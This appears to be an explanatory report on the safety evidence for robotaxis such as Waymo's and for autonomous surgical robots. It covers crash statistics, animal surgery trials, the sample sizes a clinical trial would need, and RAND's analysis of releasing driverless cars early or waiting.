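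Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property claims than human drivers and no injury claims. Over the 25.3 million miles in the later study, it had nine property claims where human drivers would have had about 78, a reduction of 88%, and two injury claims where they would have had about 26, a reduction of 92%. Swiss Re's researchers also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims.

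Waymo also beat drivers of recent models, many of which have automatic emergency braking. This counters some critics' argument, reported by Infobae, that comparing a new car full of sensors with the average American vehicle, which may be old, mostly shows how well automatic braking works. Waymo's biggest gains are also at junctions, whereas automatic braking mainly prevents a car from running into the one in front.

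The IIHS study is more independent, since none of its authors works for Waymo. Insurers fund the institute. Teoh and colleagues examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to the end of 2024. They removed minor crashes from the company's side instead of adding unreported ones to the human side. For each federal crash report, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had lacked costly sensors and a company name on its doors. They accepted a classification when two of the three researchers agreed, and otherwise discussed it. Of the 736 crashes reported across all companies, they kept 22%, including the doubtful cases.

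This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos, where human drivers would have had about 203, a rate 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly what Waymo found by a different method. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos rear-ended another vehicle twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 13 times, 40% less often than they rear-ended each other, but that difference could be chance. Waymos had a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists, but that could also be chance, since there were only three.

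Companies write the reports that Teoh and colleagues read, and the wording might favour the cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found some evidence of this when a language model classified similar reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the company's description. Jang therefore used the contact records to study rear-end crashes. Driverless cars still struck another vehicle only about once for every eight times they were struck, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal by construction.

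### Easier roads, empty cars and other biases

Waymo chooses which roads its cars use, so they don't drive on the same mix of roads as human drivers. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Slower crashes cause fewer injuries. Nobody has figures for how far people drive at each speed limit in these cities, so researchers cannot correct for the difference. They also cannot fully correct for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

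The choice of human benchmark matters even within a city. In the next table, the first two columns of figures are Waymo's. The last column shows the police-reported human rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated for the surrounding urban area.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
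| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

The two human rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Waymo's benchmark concentrates on the dense streets where its cars work and includes an estimate of unreported crashes. The IIHS rate covers a wide area that includes Oakland and excludes unreported crashes. Comparing Waymo's cars with the IIHS rate is therefore harsh on Waymo, whose own count includes minor injuries that many drivers would not report. The cars still had 47% fewer injury crashes than the IIHS rate in San Francisco and 63% fewer in Austin, with the other two cities in between. A reader who distrusts Waymo's adjustments can still conclude that its cars roughly halve injury crashes on the streets they use.

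Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was in the Waymo, so there were fewer people to hurt. Among crashes above a certain severity, Jang found that someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but the second figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers. Empty seats therefore explain about 42% of the gap in injuries per crash. They do not explain why the cars have fewer crashes or why 93% fewer pedestrians are injured. They also do not explain the fall in airbag crashes, since a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Teoh and colleagues add that empty cars are a real benefit to the public as long as robotaxis do not increase traffic.

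Waymo's authorship is less of a problem than it was before the IIHS study. The company lets anyone download its crash list and mileage, and other researchers have reviewed its methods. But the IIHS researchers also had to rely on Waymo's mileage, and two of them had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. A legal duty to report mileage, which Teoh and colleagues recommend, would remove that dependence.

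The largest gap in the figures is geographic. Waymo has published comparisons for only five of its 15 metropolitan areas, because it has not driven enough in the others. Early numbers can be misleading, as in Austin, where Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. By June 2026 the cars had driven 21 million miles there, and Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped.

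Waymo leaves motorways out of its comparison because it has driven too little on them, and it suspended its motorway rides twice in 2026, in May and November. Its good record on city streets is poor evidence of how its cars would do at 65 miles an hour, where a wrong turn into a construction zone can be far more dangerous.

### Compared with a careful driver

A driverless car can be safer than the average driver without being safer than a careful one. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so there is no crash rate for them to compare with Waymo's. Waymo's researchers instead use simulation, with a model driver called NIEON that is not impaired and always has its eyes on the developing conflict.

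In 2022 Waymo researchers simulated fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake first with a model of an attentive human driver, then with Waymo's software. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the software avoided 75%. This is some evidence that the cars react better than an attentive person, but Waymo designed both the model driver and the software, and a simulation includes only the hazards its designers put in.

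Such a comparison can miss whether the car was already going too fast for the conditions. In January 2026 a nine-year-old student ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica from behind a double-parked vehicle, and a Waymo braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before hitting the child. Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. But a careful driver might already have been going more slowly, because children were arriving at the school. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, and the NTSB opened another.

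The question about caution matters because Waymo's model compares reactions after a hazard appears, while much of careful driving is slowing down before one does. Still, Waymo's overall results would be hard to achieve without some caution. On its own benchmark, its cars have five to six times fewer injury crashes than average drivers, and the IIHS comparison gives a similar figure. To match that, careful drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as average ones, which seems unlikely. On the harsher comparison, they would need to be only about twice as safe.

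For injuries, Waymo's cars clearly meet the lowest threshold and probably meet the one Liu's respondents would tolerate. They fall far short of Mobileye's threshold, since even the 95% reduction in serious crashes is only a twentyfold improvement.

According to Infobae, Koopman argues that company safety dashboards can be a form of public relations that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams. A crash rate leaves out danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The school-bus fault, for example, hardly affected Waymo's figures because the company reported no collisions from it. NHTSA was still investigating that fault in November 2026, and a low injury rate does not rule out the risk it poses.

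### Companies without a crash rate

Other companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars that a person might have reported to the police. Some of these cars had a human supervisor on board. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that, without the mileage, nobody can tell how often these companies' cars crash. The missing distance is large, since *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that Waymo accounted for only about half of the autonomous miles in an American industry group's total in May 2025.

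Tesla's record is especially hard to judge. In February 2026 the trade site Electrek counted 14 crashes of Tesla's Austin robotaxis in federal reports and estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, most of them with an employee on board to intervene. That is one crash per 57,000 miles. Waymo's 797 crashes in six months come to roughly one per 125,000 miles, if it drove about 100 million miles in that time. The comparison is unfavourable to Tesla, but it relies on an estimated distance and a small number of crashes, and it does not adjust for their severity. Tesla has since announced 10 million autonomous miles, but that figure would help only if the company reported the driverless miles separately. Its figures for Full Self-Driving do not show how safe its driverless cars are either, because a human supervises that system.

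The Chinese companies may have driven enough to produce good evidence, but China has no public list of crashes like NHTSA's. Baidu said in November 2025 that its cars had one airbag deployment about every 10 million kilometres, or 6.3 million miles. An airbag deploys in a Waymo car about once every 20 million miles, and in any vehicle in a crash involving a Waymo about once every 3.4 million. Baidu's figure could refer to either measure, and nobody outside the company can check it, so the two fleets can't be reliably compared.

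Jang's method doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. With Waymo excluded, driverless cars still seldom struck the vehicle in front, but most of the remaining crashes involved Cruise, which no longer operates robotaxis. Jang's results also describe only the mix of crash types, which could be the same for a fleet that crashed ten times as often.

One company's driverless cars shouldn't be judged by another's, and the clearest evidence for this comes from San Francisco. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared Waymo's and Cruise's crash rates there with those of people driving for Uber, who are probably a better match for robotaxis than the general public. Waymo had driven about a million miles in its driverless pilot, and Cruise about 750,000 across two permits. Waymo's cars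 crashed less often than the Uber drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often.

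## What surgical robots have done without a surgeon's hands

No autonomous surgical robot has a record comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles. Each of the main experiments on soft tissue had between four and eight subjects, all animals or organs taken from animals. Robots that mill bone, reshape the cornea or harvest hair have treated patients for years, but they work on parts of the body that staff can hold still.

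### Sewing a pig's bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews together the two ends of bowel left after a surgeon removes a diseased section. If the join leaks into the abdomen, it can cause a deadly infection.

Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016) describes the first study, by a team from Children's National Health System in Washington and Johns Hopkins University. The researchers put fluorescent markers along the edges of the bowel. One camera followed the markers while another recorded the tissue in three dimensions. The software planned the stitches and adjusted the plan as the tissue slipped. Physics Today's *Surgical robot performs first autonomous procedure* (2016) reports that the robot, STAR, sewed pig bowel in the laboratory and in four live piglets. The bowel lay outside the body, where the team could hold it steady.

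Five surgeons did the same job as the robot STAR by open surgery, by keyhole surgery and with a teleoperated robot. STAR's stitches were more even than theirs and its joins resisted leaks better, but it took 35 to 57 minutes, while open surgery took eight.

*Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016) reports in its abstract that STAR's results were better than those of expert surgeons. But people intervened in about 40% of trials, for instance to hold the thread, according to Strickland in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*. In a later paper, the same group counted stitches instead of trials and reported that 57.8% needed no adjustment. Blake Hannaford, a surgical roboticist at the University of Washington, told Strickland that people had also placed the markers, and that surgeons often join bowel with a stapler in seconds.

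In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) moved the operation inside the abdomen, which is harder because the bowel moves with every breath and the instruments have to work through small openings. STAR planned and stitched during the pauses between breaths. It offered the operator two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners. It scanned the bowel again after each stitch and prompted the operator to start a new plan if the tissue had shifted by more than 3 millimetres.

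For the main comparison with surgeons, the researchers used artificial bowel on a motorised platform that imitated breathing.

| | STAR | Keyhole surgery by hand | Da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins completed | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Extra needle attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes |

STAR then operated on four live pigs, and a surgeon operated by hand on a fifth. For safety, STAR's operator had more to do than in the tests on artificial bowel and had to approve each firing of the needle. Of STAR's 86 stitches, 29 needed manual adjustments, which averaged almost 4 millimetres. The surgeon repositioned the needle nine times in 21 stitches, a slightly higher rate, but with so few stitches the difference could easily be chance. STAR took 62 minutes on average and the surgeon took 26.

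A week later, the wounds had healed similarly. The researchers then raised the pressure inside each join. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's held at 1.2 pounds per square inch, the highest pressure in the test, but STAR's other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12. Evenly spaced stitches are supposed to prevent leaks, but four pigs are too few to show how often STAR's joins would hold.

### Clipping and cutting for a gallbladder removal

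STAR's engineers programmed it for one task. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained a robot on examples instead. The team, which included Axel Krieger, one of STAR's developers, used da Vinci instruments to clip and cut the duct and artery that connect a gallbladder to the rest of the body.

The software has two layers. The upper layer uses the camera images to produce a short instruction in ordinary English. Usually this is the next task, but if a movement has gone wrong, it is a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower layer turns the instruction and the images into movements of the instruments. Because the instructions are in English, a surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking to it.

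Kim and colleagues trained the two layers on about 18,000 demonstrations with more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations a person deliberately set up a problem, such as a missed grasp, and then showed the robot how to recover. Recovery matters because the operation has many steps, 17 by ZME Science's count. A robot that completed each step 99% of the time and could not recover from a failure would finish all 17 only 84% of the time.

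The robot succeeded without intervention on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had trained on. It corrected itself about six times per gallbladder. A video on the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier reaching around both tubes before the upper layer redirects it to one. The robot was nearly 41% slower than a surgeon, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*.

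Eight successes out of eight do not prove that the robot is reliable, because a robot that failed 31% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars.

The task was also easier than an operation on a patient. The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and nothing blocked the camera's view. In one test the researchers added red dye, and the robot still performed well, but the dye did not flow as blood does from a cut artery. The robot did only the clipping and cutting, although Krieger called the work "really a full procedure". A surgeon must first clear away fat and identify each tube, which is when most mix-ups of the ducts happen.

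Krieger told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could always stop it and finish by hand.

### Removing a live rabbit's appendix

In September 2026 a learning robot did most of an appendix removal on live rabbits. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached motion sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of the procedure on four live rabbits. They trained software on the recordings and had it operate on four other rabbits with two robot arms.

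In three of the four rabbits, the robot gripped the appendix, lifted it, brought in a second instrument and cut through the tissue with an electric current. This took 15 to 34 seconds, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments. In the fourth rabbit, a safety program stopped one arm at the handover because a joint was near its limit, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

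The surgeon still had to press a key when the operation reached each new phase, because the software uses only the last fifth of a second of input and cannot work out how far the operation has got. Yee and colleagues had built a second program to recognise the phase from video, but during the live operations its output matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In simulation, the robot safely lifted the appendix in 81% of runs without a program like this, but in only 31% when it relied on one. In the gallbladder experiment, the upper layer identified each new phase without a surgeon, but on dead tissue.

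Two of the team's other findings show how hard it is to test such robots without live animals. Earlier training on dead rabbits made almost no difference once the software had enough recordings from live ones. And as the researchers let more of the image-processing network adapt to the task, the software predicted a surgeon's recorded movements slightly better, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. A company therefore cannot show that a surgical robot is safe just by comparing its choices with recordings of good surgeons.

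Other robots have done smaller parts of an operation. Yee and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a robot trained in simulation held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal. In *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (2026), a robot grasped bowel and pulled it aside in 17 of 20 attempts while a person controlled a second instrument. Another task is controlling the camera, where an error can delay the surgeon but does not cut anything. The system in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* did this throughout whole soft-tissue operations in living bodies and provided a better view than a human assistant did.

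Cutting out a tumour is much further off. Most robots in this research have made only the first cut in the surface, according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on removing part of a kidney. One of the more advanced robots peeled a rubber tumour off a soft pad, but it didn't cut out the margin of healthy tissue that a cancer surgeon would take.

### From animals to patients

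Some of the first people treated by autonomous robots were dental patients. In 2017 a robot in Xi'an, China, drilled into a woman's jawbone and fitted two implants while dentists watched. In 2024 the American company Perceptive announced that its robot had prepared a patient's tooth for a crown. Teeth and jaws are rigid, like the bones that other robots mill.

Soft-tissue robots are at an earlier stage. The kidney paper describes autonomous surgery as largely confined to academic research, partly because of ethical and regulatory concerns. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of AI in chest-cancer surgery, reports no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI.

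Intuitive is in a strong position to change this. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci operations in 2025, and a teleoperated robot can record every movement of its instruments. Yee's team needed special sensors to collect that kind of data. But the company has favoured assisting surgeons over replacing them. In 2024 Gary Guthart, then its chief executive, and the roboticist Ken Goldberg argued in *Science Robotics* for "augmented dexterity", in which a robot does a subtask such as suturing while a surgeon supervises closely and can take over. Force feedback helps a surgeon who is controlling the instruments, and Intuitive's news in September 2026 was European clearance for it on the da Vinci 5, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*.

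### Robots that already cut to a plan

Before the TSolution One robot mills a bone, the surgical team plans the cuts on a CT scan, fixes the leg in place and matches the scan to the patient's bone. If the bone shifts during milling, the plan no longer fits, and the team has to match the scan to the bone again before the robot can continue.

The ARTAS iX hair transplant robot tracks a moving target, as an eye laser does. Its cameras follow each follicle, and its software chooses the punch's angle and adjusts when the patient moves. A mistake may waste a follicle, which is far less serious than cutting a bile duct.

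The third robot that Lee and colleagues placed at Level 3 in their survey of FDA clearances takes prostate samples. It proposes where to take them and positions the needle guide, but the doctor can change the plan. None of the three robots operates freely on soft tissue.

Lee and colleagues found published clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots in their survey. They found such data more often for the more autonomous robots, including all three at Level 3 and three of the four at Level 2. FDA records mentioned machine learning in only two of the 49, where it helped with tasks such as moving the camera and taking measurements.

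### What goes wrong when a surgeon is in control

Autonomous robots should be at least as safe as teleoperated ones, whose safety record is hard to measure. The largest study of teleoperated robots' failures is *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016). Nancy Leveson, whose view of safety Dietterich later adopted, was a co-author. The team used software to search MAUDE, the FDA's public database of problems with medical devices, and found 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that time, and the vast majority had no reported problem.

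The table gives the main types of malfunction. "Switched" means that the surgical team finished the operation by another technique.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Sparks or damaged covers on instrument tips | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Instruments moved without a command or did not work | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
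| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Loss or blurring of the video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

System errors and video faults seldom injured anyone, but they led to most of the switches to another technique. In these cases a surgeon was already there to finish the operation. An autonomous robot would also depend on cameras, cables and computers that can fail.

Of 410 injury reports made before 2013, 29 attributed the injury to a mistake by the surgeon or staff, while 254 involved a malfunction. These reports may understate how many injuries could be prevented by taking the instruments out of human hands. Manufacturers and distributors filed 98% of all the reports, and a surgeon's mistake is less likely to reach the database if the device worked properly.

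Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated a rate of about 83 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, which they treat as a lower limit. Studies by individual hospitals found malfunctions in about 3% of robotic operations, more than six times the share in the FDA reports. Earlier studies found complications in 2% or more of operations, compared with 0.08% in the reports.

The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report. In 2013 the rate rose to about one report per 100 operations, after the manufacturer had changed its reporting practices and the press had covered the robot's safety. The number of operations is uncertain too, because the researchers estimated part of it from graphs in the manufacturer's presentations to investors. A report does not prove that the robot caused the harm. Of 86 death reports, 43 listed the ordinary risks of surgery as the cause,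 and 27 listed no cause.

Reported deaths in robotic surgery were about nine times as common in heart, chest, head and neck operations as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. The first group is more complex, and surgeons had less practice doing those operations with a robot. A company could therefore make an autonomous robot look safe by giving it easy cases, just as a robotaxi company could by choosing quiet streets.

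Later studies of the FDA database have the same weaknesses. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 reports on robot-assisted hip replacements from 2017 to 2021, and more than half of the problems were hardware failures during the operation. In gynaecology reports from 2010 to 2020, most instrument malfunctions involved accessories and not the robot itself, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*. Engineers can use these studies to learn what to repair, but the studies cannot show whether a robot is safer than a surgeon operating by hand.

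### Why surgery produces less evidence than driving

A robotaxi adds to its driving record on every trip, but each live-animal trial of an autonomous surgical robot needs an anaesthetic, a surgical team and approval from an ethics committee. Yee's team operated on four rabbits in a single day and said it tested no more because such experiments are difficult.

One operation also reveals less about the next than one drive does. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* compares a patient's anatomy to the road and its surroundings, and identifies anatomy as the main obstacle to autonomous surgery. People's organs differ in shape and position, and different organs can have similar textures. Waymo can map a street before its cars drive there, and the street will be almost the same the next day, but a patient's soft tissue will have moved between the scan and the operation.

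The results of surgery take longer to appear than those of driving. A car's computer registers a collision at once, but a bowel join may leak several days after the operation, and a tumour that the surgeon did not fully remove may take years to grow back. In Alemzadeh's sample, 64 of the 86 deaths happened after the operation. By then it can be hard to tell whether the cause was the robot, the surgeon, the nursing or the original disease.

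Near misses are the hardest evidence to collect. American robotaxi companies have to report even minor collisions to one regulator. But if a surgeon almost cuts the wrong duct and notices in time, the near miss often goes unreported, and hospitals have no shared record that would let others learn from it. In keyhole surgery by hand, the camera's video is usually the only record of how the instruments moved.

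Success with simulated soft tissue does not yet reliably carry over to real tissue, so Yee and colleagues used their simulator only to choose between designs.

### A trial that could settle the question

To show that a robot matches surgeons, researchers would have to assign patients at random to one or the other and count complications that matter to patients. For a bowel join, the obvious one is a leak within, say, 30 days. The doctors who diagnose leaks should not know whether a surgeon or a robot did the sewing. Surgeons in the comparison group should be free to use staplers if they normally would, which would answer Hannaford's objection. If a surgeon takes over from the robot, the patient should still count in the robot's group, because otherwise the results would leave out the robot's worst cases.

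No trial can prove that two complication rates are exactly equal. Researchers instead choose a margin, d, and test whether the robot is worse than surgeons by less than that. If both have a true complication rate of p, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d².

With these values, a robot that is worse than the surgeons by the full margin has a 2.5% chance of passing, and one that is as good as they are has a 90% chance.

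The STAR researchers said in 2016 that complications such as leaks occur in nearly 20% of colorectal operations. If the surgeons' leak rate is 20% and the robot's may not exceed 25%, a trial comparing them needs about 1,345 patients in each group. Many hospitals report fewer leaks, and rarer complications require larger trials. In the table, the highest acceptable rate is always a quarter above the surgeons' rate. The figure for bile duct injuries is a commonly quoted estimate.

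| Complication | Surgeons' rate | Highest acceptable rate | Patients in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak from a bowel join | 20% | 25% | about 2,700 |
| Leak from a bowel join, at better hospitals | 10% | 12.5% | about 6,100 |
| Bile duct injury in gallbladder removal | 0.3% | 0.375% | about 223,000 |

Several large hospitals could run the first of these trials in a few years. The last would need almost a third of the people who have their gallbladders removed in the United States each year. Researchers would probably have to accept a wider margin for bile duct injuries, or approve the robot on other evidence and keep counting injuries afterwards.

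A robot that was clearly better than surgeons could pass a much smaller trial. If its true leak rate were 15% and the surgeons' were 20%, about 600 patients would be enough to show that its rate was less than five percentage points higher than theirs. STAR's even stitches give some reason to hope for a lower leak rate, but its two weak joins in pigs are a reason for caution.

Even a successful trial would not test full autonomy if a surgeon stood by throughout, as any responsible hospital would require at first. The results would measure the combined performance of the robot and the surgeon, just as Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving measure that of the car and its driver. Researchers would also have to record how often the surgeon took over. They would need to see about 3,000 operations in a row without a takeover to be 95% sure that the surgeon has to take over in fewer than one in 1,000.

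## Whether to deploy early or wait

Proving that driverless cars prevent deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and companies can only drive that far by putting the cars on public roads. Regulators therefore have to decide whether to allow the cars before they have proof. Supporters of early release say that people will also die if regulators wait, because human drivers will keep having fatal crashes in the meantime.

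### The argument for early release

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human drivers kill many people now.
2. A driverless car only has to be somewhat safer than a human driver to prevent some of those deaths.
3. Driverless cars get safer as companies learn from using them.
4. So delay costs lives, both during the wait and for years afterwards.

An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, about 100 a day, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. That was down from 39,254 in 2024, and FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a further national fall of 2.5% in the first half of 2026. People drove nearly all of the miles traveled in this period. If human driving keeps getting safer, a forecast that holds the death rate constant will overestimate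 how many deaths a delay would cause.

The second premise holds only if driverless cars replace human driving. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) warns that robotaxis may instead add trips, or attract passengers from public transport, which it describes as 95% safer than cars. A driverless car that is 10% safer than a human driver would cause more deaths than it prevents if more than a tenth of its miles were ones nobody would otherwise have driven. Robotaxis could easily exceed that share, since they drive empty between passengers. A car that is 90% safer would save lives unless more than nine-tenths of its miles were extra.

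Streetsblog also points out that road injuries and deaths have not fallen in San Francisco or Phoenix since Waymo arrived. That is weak evidence against the cars, because Waymo probably drives too few of the miles in either city to change the totals much.

The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Rare faults show up sooner in a large fleet than in a small one, and the company can then repair every car. The World Economic Forum's *AI's trolley problem can lead us to surprising conclusions* gives the example of Tesla's Smart Summon, which drives a car out of a parking space to its owner. Early users complained, and Tesla used their data to improve the feature within weeks. But Waymo's rate of injury crashes barely changed as its mileage grew almost fivefold, perhaps because the rate was already low or because the cars had moved into areas where driving is harder.

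### RAND's calculation

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND quantified this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates the deaths in each year with and without driverless cars. The user supplies assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly driverless cars will spread, how safe they will be at first and later, whether owners can upgrade them, and how human driving will change. The model does not predict any of these inputs, so its results depend on the user's guesses.

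Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios for introducing autonomous cars. Releasing the cars early saved more lives in the short term in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Waiting never saved more lives in the long term. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the scenarios in detail.

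| | Release at 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Much depends on the third row, where the cars released early become nearly perfect five years before the delayed cars go on sale. This is because Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster when more of them are in use. If companies could perfect the cars without wide use, the delay would be shorter and the two policies might save similar numbers of lives. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that companies could do this. Medical Xpress (2017) quotes Groves as saying that nearly perfect cars "may be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment".

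Waymo has done better than expected. Its cars account for less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive, yet they have about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets. A company whose cars are only 10% safer than human drivers will therefore find it hard to argue that it must sell them widely to improve them. But Waymo achieved its record by driving on public roads, so that record supports a limited release more than it supports keeping the cars off the road.

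Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, when the study came out. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the study. Kalra thought the best time to release driverless cars was probably somewhere between when they became slightly better than human drivers and when they were nearly perfect. She favored waiting past the first point because one crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry.

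### How a backlash could reverse the result

A smaller calculation makes it easier to see how much a backlash matters. Suppose that, without driverless cars, 36,640 people would die on American roads every year for the next 30 years. The number of lives that driverless cars save in a year is then

36,640 × their share of all miles × the reduction in the death rate.

The table compares early release with a ten-year wait. The shares and safety levels are invented.

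| | Years 1–10 | Years 11–20 | Years 21–30 | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | 10% of miles, 10% safer | 40% of miles, 50% safer | 80% of miles, 90% safer | 341,000 |
| Ten-year wait | None | 10% of miles, 90% safer | 50% of miles, 90% safer | 198,000 |
| Early release, then a ban | 10% of miles, 10% safer | None | 40% of miles, 50% safer | 77,000 |

Releasing autonomous cars early saves many more lives than waiting if nothing interrupts the rollout, although it saves fewer than 4,000 in the first ten years. Most of the advantage comes later, because more people are already using the cars when they become very safe.

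The last row keeps the other assumptions but adds a disaster after ten years, which leads the government to ban driverless cars for a decade. The industry then resumes where it left off. In this case, early release saves far fewer lives than waiting. Even if waiting carried no risk of such a ban, early release would save more lives on average unless its chance of leading to a ban was above 54%.

A ten-year national ban could plausibly follow the release of cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. Cruise lost its permits in 2023 after one woman's injury, which it had not fully disclosed, although Waymo kept operating. In the first decade of this example, about 3,300 people a year would die in crashes of driverless cars, even though the cars were 10% safer than human drivers. The public would be very unlikely to accept that. The risk of a backlash is therefore a strong reason not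 to release such cars, but a much weaker reason to hold back cars as safe as Waymo's.

Slower learning could also reverse the result. If the early cars became only 20% safer in the second decade and 30% in the third, they would save about 121,000 lives, fewer than the cars released after a wait. But this assumes that the delayed cars still become 90% safer. If a company could make them that safe through testing, it could normally send the same software to cars already on the road. Slower learning would matter most if the older cars lacked the sensors or computers that the software needs.

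### The case for waiting

A crash rate does not distinguish ordinary mistakes from ones a sober human driver would hardly ever make. In May 2026 Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo near San Francisco when it struggled to merge beside roadworks. According to CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, the car then accelerated along the closed lane for about 20 seconds, with police behind it. Slade said they felt helpless because they could not take the wheel and nobody answered their call.

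Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London, argues that robotaxis may be safer than people but still fail in entirely new ways, according to Investor.bg's *Авария на роботаксита в Китай разкрива по-широките рискове от автономните коли*. The way cars fail matters as well as the total harm, even though a person hit by a robotaxi is no worse off than one hit by a drunk driver, because people protect themselves by predicting what drivers will do. Road workers can stand behind a row of cones because drivers nearly always stay on the other side, and the workers lose that protection if cars drive between the cones.

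Another reason to wait is that cars with the same software can all fail at once, as Baidu's robotaxis did in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out of cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Nobody was hurt, but one passenger reported being stuck for more than 90 minutes.

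The danger from a fault shared by every car grows with the size of the fleet. A software release that caused one death every 10 million miles, about nine times the human rate, would kill someone about every 18 days at Waymo's present mileage. The company might find the fault after the first death. If cars running that software drove 80% of all American miles, it would kill about 730 people a day. RAND's model has no input for such a fault. This danger is a good reason to enlarge a fleet slowly and to install new software on a few cars first, but it does not require keeping every driverless car off the road.

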